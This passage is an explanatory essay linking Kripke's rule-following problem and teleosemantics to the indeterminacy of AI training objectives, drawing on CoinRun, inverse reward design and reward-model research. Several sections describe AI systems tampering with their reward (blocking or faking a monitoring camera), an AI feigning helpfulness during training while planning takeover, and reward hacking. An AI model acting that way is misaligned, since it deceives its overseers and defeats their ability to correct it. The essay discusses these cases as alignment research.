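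The color sensor in the maze is a machine of this kind. If it returns 0 at a blue door, the engineers will probably say that it failed to detect a door, while someone who thinks it is meant to detect red things will say that it worked. Kripke's argument implies that the sensor's behavior alone doesn't favor either description, though the written reward code may.

### What a frog's snapping is for

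Hearts have the function of pumping because natural selection favored hearts that pump. A heart that stops pumping has therefore malfunctioned, even if nobody designed it. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that use such functions to explain what mental states are about.

These theories answer a problem that Jerry Fodor raised for a cruder view, on which a mental representation is about whatever causes it. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Paper has now caused her cat-representation, so on the crude view the representation means "cat or crumpled paper" and she has made no mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. On a teleosemantic theory, taking the paper for a cat can count as an error if the representation's function is to respond to cats and not to paper.

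Fodor objected that functions are themselves ambiguous. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which in its natural habitat is usually a fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that if flies and small dark moving things always coincided there, snapping at either was equally adaptive. If the frog snaps at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past it, it has made a mistake only if its function is to detect flies rather than small dark moving things.

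Defenders of teleosemantics usually reply that selection is a causal process. Hearts make a thumping noise whenever they pump, but only the pumping helped animals to survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. The reply works less well for the frog, because both properties contributed causally. Frogs got food by responding to small dark moving things. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that *uses* the representation. The frog's prey-catching system helped frogs survive only when food was there, so she concludes that the representation means "frog food". Karen Neander looks at the system that *produces* it. The frog's visual system never responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favored it for doing so, and she concludes that the content is something like "small, dark, moving thing". Nicholas Agar combines the two as "small, dark, moving food".

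The two main views differ even more sharply on a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski. His imaginary kimu are color-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. They climb a hill each morning to look at red things, and so happen to avoid predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Neander's theory, the brain state that red things now cause in the kimu means red, while on Millikan's it means that there are fewer snorf in the direction of the red thing, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf.

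Training also favors behavior because of its results, so similar theories could apply to what an agent learned to pursue. On a theory like Millikan's, the agent would have learned to pursue what had to be present for it to earn reward, which with a color sensor was something red. On a theory like Neander's, it would have learned to pursue what its network responded to, which could have been the shape of the doors. The causal reply therefore helps, because it adds facts about the sensor and the network that are missing from the list of rewards. But it doesn't settle which of these facts should count when they support different answers.

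### Dispositions, naturalness, simplicity and community

The most widely discussed answer to Kripke's skeptic is that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with sums. Applied to a training objective, this answer implies that the values outside the training data are those the process behind the feedback would have assigned. The loss on an infant's X-ray would depend on the verdict the hospital's radiologist would have given if she had seen it.

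Kripke's skeptic objects that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many sums, since nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be there unchanged, whereas a person would need a vastly larger brain to add such numbers. Boghossian's reply seems weaker for many training objectives than for arithmetic, since a radiologist could look at any X-ray image without a larger brain.

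The objection from error is more serious. A man who always forgets to carry answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means an operation for which 28 is correct. Likewise, if a radiologist reliably overlooks one kind of hairline fracture, her dispositions make "no fracture" the right label for it. Jared Warren responds by counting only the answers that people give in normal conditions, when they are clearheaded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that any description of normal conditions could exclude every deviant rule without assuming that the person means addition. A clearheaded radiologist may also still make mistakes because she knows little about infants' bones. Kripke's skeptic adds that a disposition establishes only what someone will say, not what she *should* say, as a rule must.

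David Lewis proposed in 1983 that meaning depends partly on the world. Some properties group things that are really alike, and he called these more *natural*. On his view, when use leaves several meanings open, the most natural one is correct. Quadding is less natural than adding. Lewis calls it "worse by a disjunction" because it does different things in different cases. Boghossian sees no obvious sense of "natural" that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Burgess compares the idea to a gem cutter's light tap, which splits a crystal along a plane that was already there, and says he can respond only with an incredulous stare.

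Naturalness would rule out the stranger extensions of a training objective, such as one that rewards doors until 2100 and gems afterwards. It helps less in choosing between "door" and "red". Being a door depends on what people use a thing for, so redness is arguably the more natural property. Lewis's principle might then favor the objective that the engineers did not want, if applied to the rewards alone. In the experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, it is hard to see why a color should be more or less natural than a shape.

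Simplicity has similar attractions but adds the difficulty of choosing how to measure it. "Red" and "door" are both one short word in English, but in camera pixels red is easy to describe and a door is not. Kripke remarked that nobody had worked out the relevant measure, and that a human standard of simplicity might itself need interpreting. Tests of which functions neural networks tend to learn could provide a definite measure, but a learner's own tendencies are not obviously a standard for judging it.

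Kripke's Wittgenstein stops looking for a fact about the individual that fixes what he means, and looks instead at how the community judges him. People may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. This practice helps them decide, for instance, which grocers to trust with an order for five apples. For a training objective, the standard would be the judgments on which competent people agree. Almost everyone would call a blue door a door, so "reach a door" would cover it. Boghossian objects that if there are no facts about following rules, there can be none about whether Jones has met the community's conditions either.

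People also stop agreeing in unfamiliar cases, and there is no settled practice for deciding whether a yellow gem counts as a yellow line. George Wilson suggests that an expression's meaning is settled only over time. On that view, a later decision by the researchers could help settle it.

### If the argument works, it works against all meaning

Boghossian observes that the skeptic's arguments rely only on features of content itself. They therefore apply to anything with content, whether a word, a belief or an instruction to a machine. If they succeed, neither "door" nor the skeptic's own conclusion has a determinate meaning, and the engineers never determinately intended anything. Kripke called this result "insane and intolerable". Quus therefore can't be used to show that training objectives are less determinate than other things with content.

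This reply seems right, but it doesn't give every training objective a value everywhere. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says that a theory of content has an indeterminacy problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. By that standard, an account that didn't settle whether "reach a door" covers blue doors would have a problem, but one that didn't settle the objective's value at the yellow gem might be accurate. Rejecting the skeptic also restores meaning only to what ordinarily has it, such as engineers' words and intentions, and a list of ones and zeros never had that kind of meaning.

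## Objectives written as code

The program that produced a list of ones and zeros may give values for cases that the list leaves out. In many reinforcement learning environments, the reward is a few lines of code that read the current state and return a number. Engineers can run the same code on a state that training never reached and see what reward it returns. This makes written code the best candidate for an objective with a determinate meaning beyond the training distribution. Because the code is written in a documented language, anyone who thinks that ordinary words have meanings should think that the code has one too. This is a reply to Kripke's skeptic, who would object that a computer's physical behavior fits more than one program.

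### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues tested an objective of this kind in CoinRun, a video game from the Procgen benchmark. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives a reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, using the screen's pixels as input.

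Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to a random place that the player could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dealing with enemies and obstacles as competently as before. It may not have been completely blind to the coin, because it missed the coin less often than the researchers calculated for an agent that could not see it and touched it only by accident.

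The training algorithm has two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. On a sample of 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then replaced the end wall with one that the player could walk through. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the agent kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. In the training levels, moving right led to both the wall and the coin. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall, although the code rewarded the coin.

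Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it in the test levels, and larger shares helped more. Moving the goal only a short distance may not be enough. In a related experiment, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, and were somewhat surprised that the agent continued to rely on the corner until the region was quite large.

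### Why the moved coin is still worth 10

Nearly everyone agrees that the CoinRun agent did badly by its own training objective. The code gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin, wherever the coin is, and Langosco and colleagues could run it unchanged in the test levels. The designers' intent is also clear, since the game is about collecting coins. Both the code and the intent determine how to score the agent in the test levels, and they agree, unlike the color sensor and the designers' meaning in the blue-door case, which gave opposite results.

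Langosco and colleagues define the reward for every valid combination of a state, an action and the state that follows, so it has a value in the test levels by definition. They also distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which an agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained with, from *reward misspecification*, in which unintended behavior scores highly on the reward function. This distinction only makes sense if the training reward has values in the new situation.

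How we classify the agent's failure depends on the code. Suppose the code had given a reward of 10 for reaching the square next to the end wall, and had never checked for a coin. The rewards in the training levels would have been the same, and so would the trained agent. In the test levels, the agent would get the full reward for running past the coin. If the designers still wanted it to collect coins, the failure would be misspecification, whereas with the actual code it is goal misgeneralization.

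The verdict on the agent therefore depends on a feature of the code that had no effect on training. The verdict can still be correct, just as a clock can be wrong even though the correct time has no effect on its gears. But since that feature didn't affect training, the code, however determinate, gives engineers no reason to expect the agent to follow it in new situations.

### States that the program does not cover

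The CoinRun reward function has a value for every valid state of the game, but each state is a data structure that records things like the positions of the player and the coin. A real room with a coin in it is not such a structure. If someone used the trained network to steer a robot, the reward code could not be run on the robot's surroundings, so it would not determine whether the robot ought to collect coins.

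A chess program might have a reward of 1 for giving checkmate, −1 for suffering it and 0 for a draw. This is as clear as a reward function gets, but it is defined only for game states. To apply it to a robot acting in the wider world, someone could write a translation from the robot's surroundings into game states, but there would be several to choose from. The objective could become "win the games played in this program", "win games of chess anywhere" or "get the computer's memory to show a won position". All three match the code in every ordinary game, but they differ in whether they reward winning on a wooden board or tampering with the computer. The code has no variable for either, so it leaves the objective underspecified outside the game.

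None of this matters for an agent that only ever plays CoinRun, but it matters more for systems people want to use in open-ended settings, where nobody can list the valid states in advance.

### Lava and inverse reward design

A reward program that takes camera images or other sensor readings as input has the opposite problem, because it returns a number for almost anything. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so she trains a classifier to recognize them and writes a reward that favors short routes and penalizes grass. The robot then comes across lava. The classifier wasn't trained on lava, so its output is meaningless, and the reward code computes an arbitrary number from it. If the number is high enough, the robot drives into the lava.

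The reward for lava here is determinate, since anyone with the code and the classifier can compute it exactly. But Alice would immediately reject it, which makes lava a difficult case for any definition of alignment that uses the reward function's output as its standard.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and not as the definition of it. They call the problem of inferring the intended reward from the written one *inverse reward design*. Their main assumption is that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the environment she has in mind. To make this precise, they suppose that the reward for a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum of features, such as how many squares of dirt and grass it crosses. Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the list of these features, $w^*$ the weights that Alice really wants,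 $\tilde{w}$ the weights that she writes, and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment. The probability that she writes $\tilde{w}$ is then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right).$$

The expectation is the average value to Alice of the paths that a robot with weights $\tilde{w}$ would take in the training environment. The number $\beta$ represents her skill as a designer. Suppose one set of weights would lead Rob around the lawn on a dirt path, which is worth 3 to her, and another would lead it across the grass, which is worth 1. If $\beta = 1$, she is $e^{3-1}$, or about 7.4, times as likely to write the first set as the second, and if $\beta = 0$, she is equally likely to write either.

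Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability that some weights $w$ are the ones Alice wants, given those she wrote:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w).$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average of the features along the paths that $\tilde{w}$ produces in training, and $P(w)$ is the prior probability of $w$. The term $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, so weights that rate all behavior highly gain no advantage.

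The training environment has no lava, so no path in it crosses lava, whatever Alice writes. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero in the formula and drops out. If Rob's prior made lava weights of −5, 0 and 5 equally likely, independently of the other weights, they remain equally likely after Rob reads Alice's code. The formula thus represents underspecification as a probability distribution that Alice's code doesn't change.

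It also discards the code's values outside training, which are what made code attractive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe one of their approximations as pretending that the robot received $\beta$ expert demonstrations in the training environment instead of a reward function. This sometimes goes too far. If Alice had thought ahead and written −100 for lava, that number would be discarded too, although a designer who writes such a number almost certainly means it.

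### Planning for the worst case

The distribution over weights is useful only if Rob plans with it in the right way. Maximizing the average reward amounts to using the average weights, and the average of −5, 0 and 5 is 0, so Rob would still cross the lava if that way was shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights $w_i$ from the distribution and choose the path whose worst case is best:

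$$\xi^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

One of the sampled weights is likely to penalize lava heavily, so Rob goes around. A version that takes the worst case separately at each step was more robust. The method also needs a reference point, because whether a path looks bad in the worst case depends on what counts as zero. In a preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the average features of the training paths, which makes Rob fall back on routes like those it would have taken in training.

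Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. In the simpler versions, the agent had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In the harder ones, it had only 50 raw numbers per square. The written reward then came from either a linear regression on 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target squares or a classifier trained to tell these apart. Both return a value for lava, although nobody chose that value.

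Robots that used inverse reward design ran into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. All methods did worse when a classifier identified the squares, partly because it had a good chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. Inverse reward design also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. The robot then went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

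A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. They expect the robot will need to use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. Another option is to collect more evidence beforehand. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, treats each reward as an observation, and combines them. An engineer could also train the robot on several candidate rewards at once.

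All of these proposals assume that there is an intended reward to find. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, says that the designer knows the true reward function "implicitly". This is easy to believe about lava, because even though Alice forgot that lava might exist, she would presumably say without hesitation that she didn't want her robot to drive into it. It is less plausible that the researchers who trained an agent to find yellow lines and then showed it a yellow gem implicitly knew what reward the gem should get. Inverse reward design would leave the weight on yellow gems as uncertain as the weight on lava, so Rob couldn't tell from the wide distribution whether there is a correct weight he doesn't know or no correct weight at all.

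### The number on the box and the number the camera sees

Even if a reward formula gives the right value everywhere, its output has to reach the agent through some physical process. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent learning from such a signal "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", meaning it can never distinguish the reward it receives from whatever the reward is supposed to indicate.

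Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction between 0 and 1 of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The example deliberately removes the problem Alice had, because the number on the box is always right.

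An agent that tries to predict its rewards can explain its past data in several ways. In the *distal* model, its reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, its reward equals the number the camera records. Other models equate the reward with a number elsewhere in the chain, such as the one sent down a particular wire. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, all these models fit the data equally well.

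The agent can tell the distal model from the proximal model by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The agent receives 1, so it drops the distal model. From then on, its best way to get reward is to control what the camera sees. Cohen and Hutter argue in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, that a sufficiently powerful agent would use all the energy it could get to protect the camera, leaving none for people.

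That conclusion depends on several assumptions, which Cohen lists in the interview. The agent must be at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes running tests when their benefits outweigh their downsides, and those downsides must be small. It must not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one. It must also be able to gain enough power to secure its reward. Cohen thinks a chess-playing agent would be an exception, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a simulated board, so a rational agent would not test the alternative. The argument also applies only to agents that choose their actions to maximize future reward, and it is disputed whether training tends to produce them.

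An interviewer asked whether engineers could hold up numbers on sheets of paper during training and tell the agent that those numbers don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some way to tell it, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button, which also fits the new data. He left open whether enough such measures could make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it.

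Another approach changes how the agent uses the reward function. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose *current-RF optimization*, in which the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing from rewriting the function to return higher numbers, because its current function gives no credit for them. But putting a sheet of paper in front of a camera changes the function's input, not the function itself, so preventing that requires a further safeguard.

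The experiment with the paper shows which physical quantity the reward follows, but it doesn't show that this quantity was the objective all along. The people who set up the box wanted a better world, and they used the camera to tell the agent about it. "The rule that assigned the values" could mean the formula, in which case the reward for holding up the paper should have been 0.4, or it could mean the whole physical process from box to agent, in which case the reward was 1 and nothing went wrong. Neither the formula nor the wiring determines which of these is the rule.

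### Two ambiguities in a reward signal

A reward signal can be ambiguous about situations that never came up in training, as with lava, and about which step in a causal chain the reward was for, as with the box and the camera. Both ambiguities can arise when a person trains an agent by pressing a button. She might have rewarded two kinds of helpfulness that always went together in training but would call for different actions if the agent could brainwash someone for their own good. She might also have been rewarding the agent for helping, for making her think it had helped, or for getting the button pressed.

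The ambiguity about causes is a special case of the ambiguity about new situations. While the causal chain is intact, the button goes down exactly when the person believes she has been helped, and she believes it exactly when she has been. The candidate objectives assign different rewards only when the chain breaks, for instance if the agent presses the button itself, which didn't happen in training. "Reward for helping" and "reward for a pressed button" both fit the training record but extend it differently to new situations, just as "reach a door" and "reach something red" do.

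The causal case is harder to resolve with more data. Alice could add lava to the training maps and penalize it, but no reward can support the distal model over the proximal one, because every reward that reaches the agent is by definition a reward it received. However, what people want is usually much clearer in the causal case. Someone who sets up a magic box knows that they want a better world rather than a sheet of paper with a 1 on it.

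### What gives code its authority

Code can make an objective determinate without making it the standard by which people should judge the agent. This is clearest when the intended reward is also a program. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, includes a grid world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every box, but the "ideal" reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for each one after that. Leaving aside a small penalty for each step, an agent that pushes in one box in view of the camera scores 1 on both rewards. If it first blocks the camera with one of two boxes and then pushes both into the hole, it receives 2, but its ideal score is 0.

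The received reward and the ideal reward both assign an exact value to everything the agent can do in the grid, so they are equally determinate. Only the received reward shapes the agent. The other counts as ideal because it matches what the designers intended, and nobody could discover that by examining the code of either function.

The rules of chess have authority over a chess program's code, even when the program's designers want nothing beyond winning by those rules, as is usually the case. If a bug made the program score stalemate as a win, the designers would consult the rules and fix the code. People can give code authority by agreeing in advance to accept whatever it returns, as entrants in a programming contest may do with a scoring script.

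## Objectives given by human judgment

People can often recognize a helpful answer or a useful piece of code without being able to write a program that does so. Developers therefore ask people to judge a model's outputs and turn the judgments into rewards, either directly or through a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgments to assign rewards in their place. When people assign the rewards directly, engineers have no reward code to run on an input that never came up in training. At best, they can work out how those people would have judged the model's output, which depends on the circumstances in which we imagine them judging it.

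### Two stories about pull requests

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, tried out two short stories on other researchers. In both, an AI system learns to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Human programmers judge whether each pull request is useful. If they decide it is, they merge it and the AI gets a reward. During training, the programmers always judge correctly.

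In Scenario 1, the deployed AI builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements. Scenario 2 has the same training and outcome, but it includes the AI's reasons. The AI was already planning to take over the world during training, noticed that it was being trained, and wrote useful pull requests so that the programmers would think it was helpful.

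Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether each story showed outer misalignment (the base objective fails to match what the designers intended) or inner misalignment (the AI pursues something other than the base objective). A majority called Scenario 1 outer misalignment, and almost everyone called Scenario 2 inner misalignment. But Scenario 2 is Scenario 1 with more information, so anyone who is sure that Scenario 2 is inner misalignment should call Scenario 1 either inner or ambiguous.

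The survey was small and informal, and people changed their answers fairly quickly once they discussed them. One reader pointed out that Scenario 2 never says the AI still wants its pull requests merged, so respondents might have imagined an AI that had dropped that goal. Shah replied that the farms were there to keep people merging, and that as far as he knew no respondent had understood it differently. He suspects that researchers say "outer" when a story is about the training process and "inner" when it is about the AI's thinking. Most failures involve both, so researchers can't use this habit to classify them.

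According to Shah, even if we know everything that happened, it is unclear whether the failure is inner or outer misalignment. If the base objective is how well a pull request implements the desired feature, as judged by a human programmer, the AI on the farm is failing at its objective, which is inner misalignment. If the base objective is the probability that a human programmer will merge the pull request, the AI is doing extremely well but the objective was wrong, which is outer misalignment. Both objectives fit every reward in training. To choose between them, we need to know what reward the programmers "would have" given on the farm. Shah argues that this has no answer until someone picks a specific counterfactual, an imagined situation in which the programmers give the reward. CoinRun doesn't have this problem because everyone agrees on what it means to run the game's code on a new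 level.

### Four ways to fill in "would have"

The simplest candidate is a physical click on the merge button, regardless of why someone presses it. A second is the verdict the programmers would give on seeing the new pull request on their screens, with the same knowledge, habits and lapses of attention they had in training. A third is the verdict they would give under normal conditions, when they are rested and free to refuse. A fourth is the verdict they would give if they were fully informed, including about where the code came from and what would follow from merging it.

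Shah's print statements separate the click from the other three. Separating those three from each other requires two more cases: a farm that produces useful code, and a very long pull request with a flaw that a tired programmer would miss but a rested one would notice.

| Whose verdict counts | Useless print statement from the farm | Useful code from the farm | Long pull request with a subtle flaw |
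|---|---|---|---|
| The physical click | merge | merge | merge, if the programmer is tired |
| The programmers as they were | reject | merge | merge, if they were usually tired |
| The programmers under normal conditions | reject | merge | reject |
| The programmers fully informed | reject | depends on what they are judging | reject |

If the click defines the objective, the AI in both of Shah's scenarios receives full reward and the misalignment is outer. If any of the other three counterfactuals defines the objective, the AI receives no reward and the misalignment is inner.

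The entry for fully informed programmers and useful code shows that we have to specify the task as well as the evaluator. A programmer who knows about the farm can still truthfully say that the code is useful if she has to judge only that, but she will reject the AI's behavior if she has to judge everything it did. In Scenario 2, a programmer with this broader task who knew about the AI's plans would also have withheld rewards that the actual programmers gave in training, so her verdicts would contradict the training record and could not extend it.

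One commenter on Shah's argument objected that we often do know what people would have said because we can ask them, and added that their answer would have no causal influence on the trained model anyway. Asking works well for a pull request that is only slightly unusual. But to ask a programmer about the farm, someone has to decide whether to show her only the print statement or to describe the farm too, which already means choosing a counterfactual. The same problem arose with the radiologist whose dispositions might settle what "fracture" means, since people had to say which conditions count as normal.

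### Badly sampled or badly defined

Another comment on the scenarios used a framework from *Reframing inner alignment* (davidad, 2022), which starts from a function $J(\pi)$ that scores a whole policy $\pi$, including what it does in situations that training never samples. One task is to find a $J$ whose best policies are desirable, and another is to find a policy that gets close to the highest possible score on $J$. The second task is difficult because training estimates $J$ from a finite sample of situations.

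According to the commenter, the farm could be a failure at either task. The scoring function might have been well defined, as the average result of people's thinking when they evaluate pull requests under normal circumstances. In that case the developers sampled it badly, because they never tested the AI outside those circumstances. Or the physical process of people clicking merge buttons might have defined the function, in which case the AI optimized it well but it was the wrong function. The commenter preferred the second interpretation, called the function in both scenarios "ill-defined", and concluded that both are mainly failures to specify the reward. Shah agreed that the scenarios are ambiguous in this way.

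But "ill-defined" seems the wrong word for the clicks. A function that counts clicks is a bad objective, but it has a definite value on the farm. The function that averages people's thinking under normal circumstances has one too, at least if we can say what is normal. The objective is indeterminate in the sense that matters here because no fact makes one of these functions *the* scoring function.

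In a reply to questions about the framework, davidad explained that the first task is to define $J$ as a unique mathematical function, however hard it is to compute, and that this requires a formal model of the world. Completing that task would remove the ambiguity. But nobody has such a function for "useful in the opinion of a programmer", and people turn to human judgment largely because they can't write one.

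### The evaluator without faults

The more we idealize the evaluator, the less useful the distinction between outer and inner alignment becomes. Fully informed programmers may still seem the obvious choice of evaluator, since nobody wants a standard that rewards deception or force.

Let $R_c(x)$ be the reward that the evaluator would give to behavior $x$ under conditions $c$, and let $I(x)$ be the value that the designers intended it to have. The base objective is outer misaligned if $R_c(x) \neq I(x)$ for some $x$. Suppose we find such an $x$ and blame it on a fault in the conditions. Perhaps the evaluator was tired, or the AI had deceived her. We then change $c$ to remove the fault and look for another difference. If we continue until there are none left, we have

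$$R_c(x) = I(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The base objective is now the same as the designers' intention. Outer alignment is a match between the two, so it holds automatically for every AI system with such an evaluator, including the one that builds farms, and any failure has to be inner. Defining the base objective as the physical click has nearly the opposite effect, because an AI that gets people to click by any means is then perfectly aligned with it.

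Idealizing the evaluator only partway avoids this. A contractor who loves jokes might reward them in customer service even when she knows that the company wants none. If we give her more knowledge but keep her taste, we can still ask whether the objective is outer aligned, because her judgments may differ from what the company wants. But someone has to decide which of her traits are faults and which are part of the objective, and the rewards she gave in training don't determine this. Idealization also can't produce a value for $I(x)$ where the designers had no intention, as may be true of the yellow gem.

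### What InstructGPT's labelers were told to value

The same difficulty arises with real systems. OpenAI trained its language model InstructGPT on human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model would still advise a user on the best ways to rob a grocery store. Shah and his colleagues considered this a possible example of goal misgeneralization, because the model was competently doing something that would probably have earned a low reward.

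They then learned that OpenAI had told its labelers, the people who rated the answers, to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness during training. Detailed advice on robbery might therefore have earned a high reward, which would make the answer a case of reward misspecification. The classification depends on what the labelers were told, even though the answer and the model that wrote it are the same either way.

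Shah classifies the model's advice by asking how the labelers would have reacted if the model had politely declined to answer. If they would have preferred the refusal, the advice counts as misgeneralization, and otherwise it counts as misspecification. His team asked the researchers who had built InstructGPT, and they guessed that some labelers would have given a high score and others a low one. So even with the instructions fixed, "the reward the labelers would have given" may have no single value. Shah expects such cases to become harder to classify as systems become more complicated.

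People also disagree about answers they have rated. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two datasets, one in which several people rated the same answer from 0 to 4 and another in which several people chose between the same two answers. It checked the ratings for separate clusters and for polarization between low and high scores, and found that disagreement over a single answer often had a clear structure.

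An extension of a training objective beyond the training distribution has to keep every value that training assigned, which assumes that each input has one value. If three of five raters score an answer 0 and the other two score it 4, developers can record the average, 1.6, which no rater gave. They could also record the majority's score, 0, or the score of a randomly chosen rater. Each method produces a different training objective, and these objectives differ even within the training distribution.

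### Means and ends in a single choice

Even one person's clear choice can leave open what she valued. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them to be healthy. An assistant trying to please her should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that confusing what a person wants as a means with what she wants for its own sake can have severe consequences.

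They write $r$ for the person's true reward, which covers only what she wants for its own sake, and $V_*$ for the value function, which measures how much reward she can expect to follow from each state if the agent behaves optimally. A learned reward $\hat{r}$ *conflates* the two if, for some positive number $c$ and constant $k$,

$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*.$$

The degree of conflation, $\beta$, is above 0 and at most 1. The numbers $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the reward.

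Their main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step and reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which has a large reward $M$ and leads straight back to the common state. The best policy always moves on.

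If $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$, one full round takes 102 steps on average and earns $20 - 1 = 19$, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1, because that state leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, a full round earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the learned reward stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however slight, this happens once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

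They also explain how such a reward can come from human judgments. In the usual method, people choose between two short clips of behavior, and the learning algorithm assumes they compare the total reward within each clip. But people may also consider where a clip ends and what is likely to happen next. If they do, and the clips they compare are single steps that together link all the states, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant, even with unlimited data.

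Better-informed evaluators wouldn't help either. The people in this model already know exactly how much reward will follow from each state, and they correctly prefer the clip that leads to the goal. The error is treating their preference for a means as a preference for an end. Both interpretations can fit the same choices, but they imply different behavior once an agent can have the means without the end.

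Something similar happened in an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the agent then stayed on the top rung without going for the key. It is easy to say what the human evaluators wanted in this case, but it would be less obvious for a hypothetical AI therapist that learns from transcripts of treatment for obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI rewarded for these short successes might repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward.

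The theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. They expect a looser mixture of reward and anticipated reward to cause similar problems, but they leave the question of how often to future work.

### How a reward model fills the gaps

People are too slow and expensive to judge every output in a long training run, so developers usually train a reward model on a limited set of human choices. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer $y_2$ with probability

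$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1))}},$$

where $r$ is the score from the reward model. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring response is about 73 percent. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, so human choices fix only the differences between scores for the same prompt. This freedom is representational, since adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which response is best.

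Scores for responses unlike any that people compared pose a more serious problem. A trained reward model returns a number for every text, including texts that its labelers never saw and might have found baffling, just as the robot's reward code computed a number for lava. The number depends on both the human choices and the reward model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some functions that fit those choices over others.

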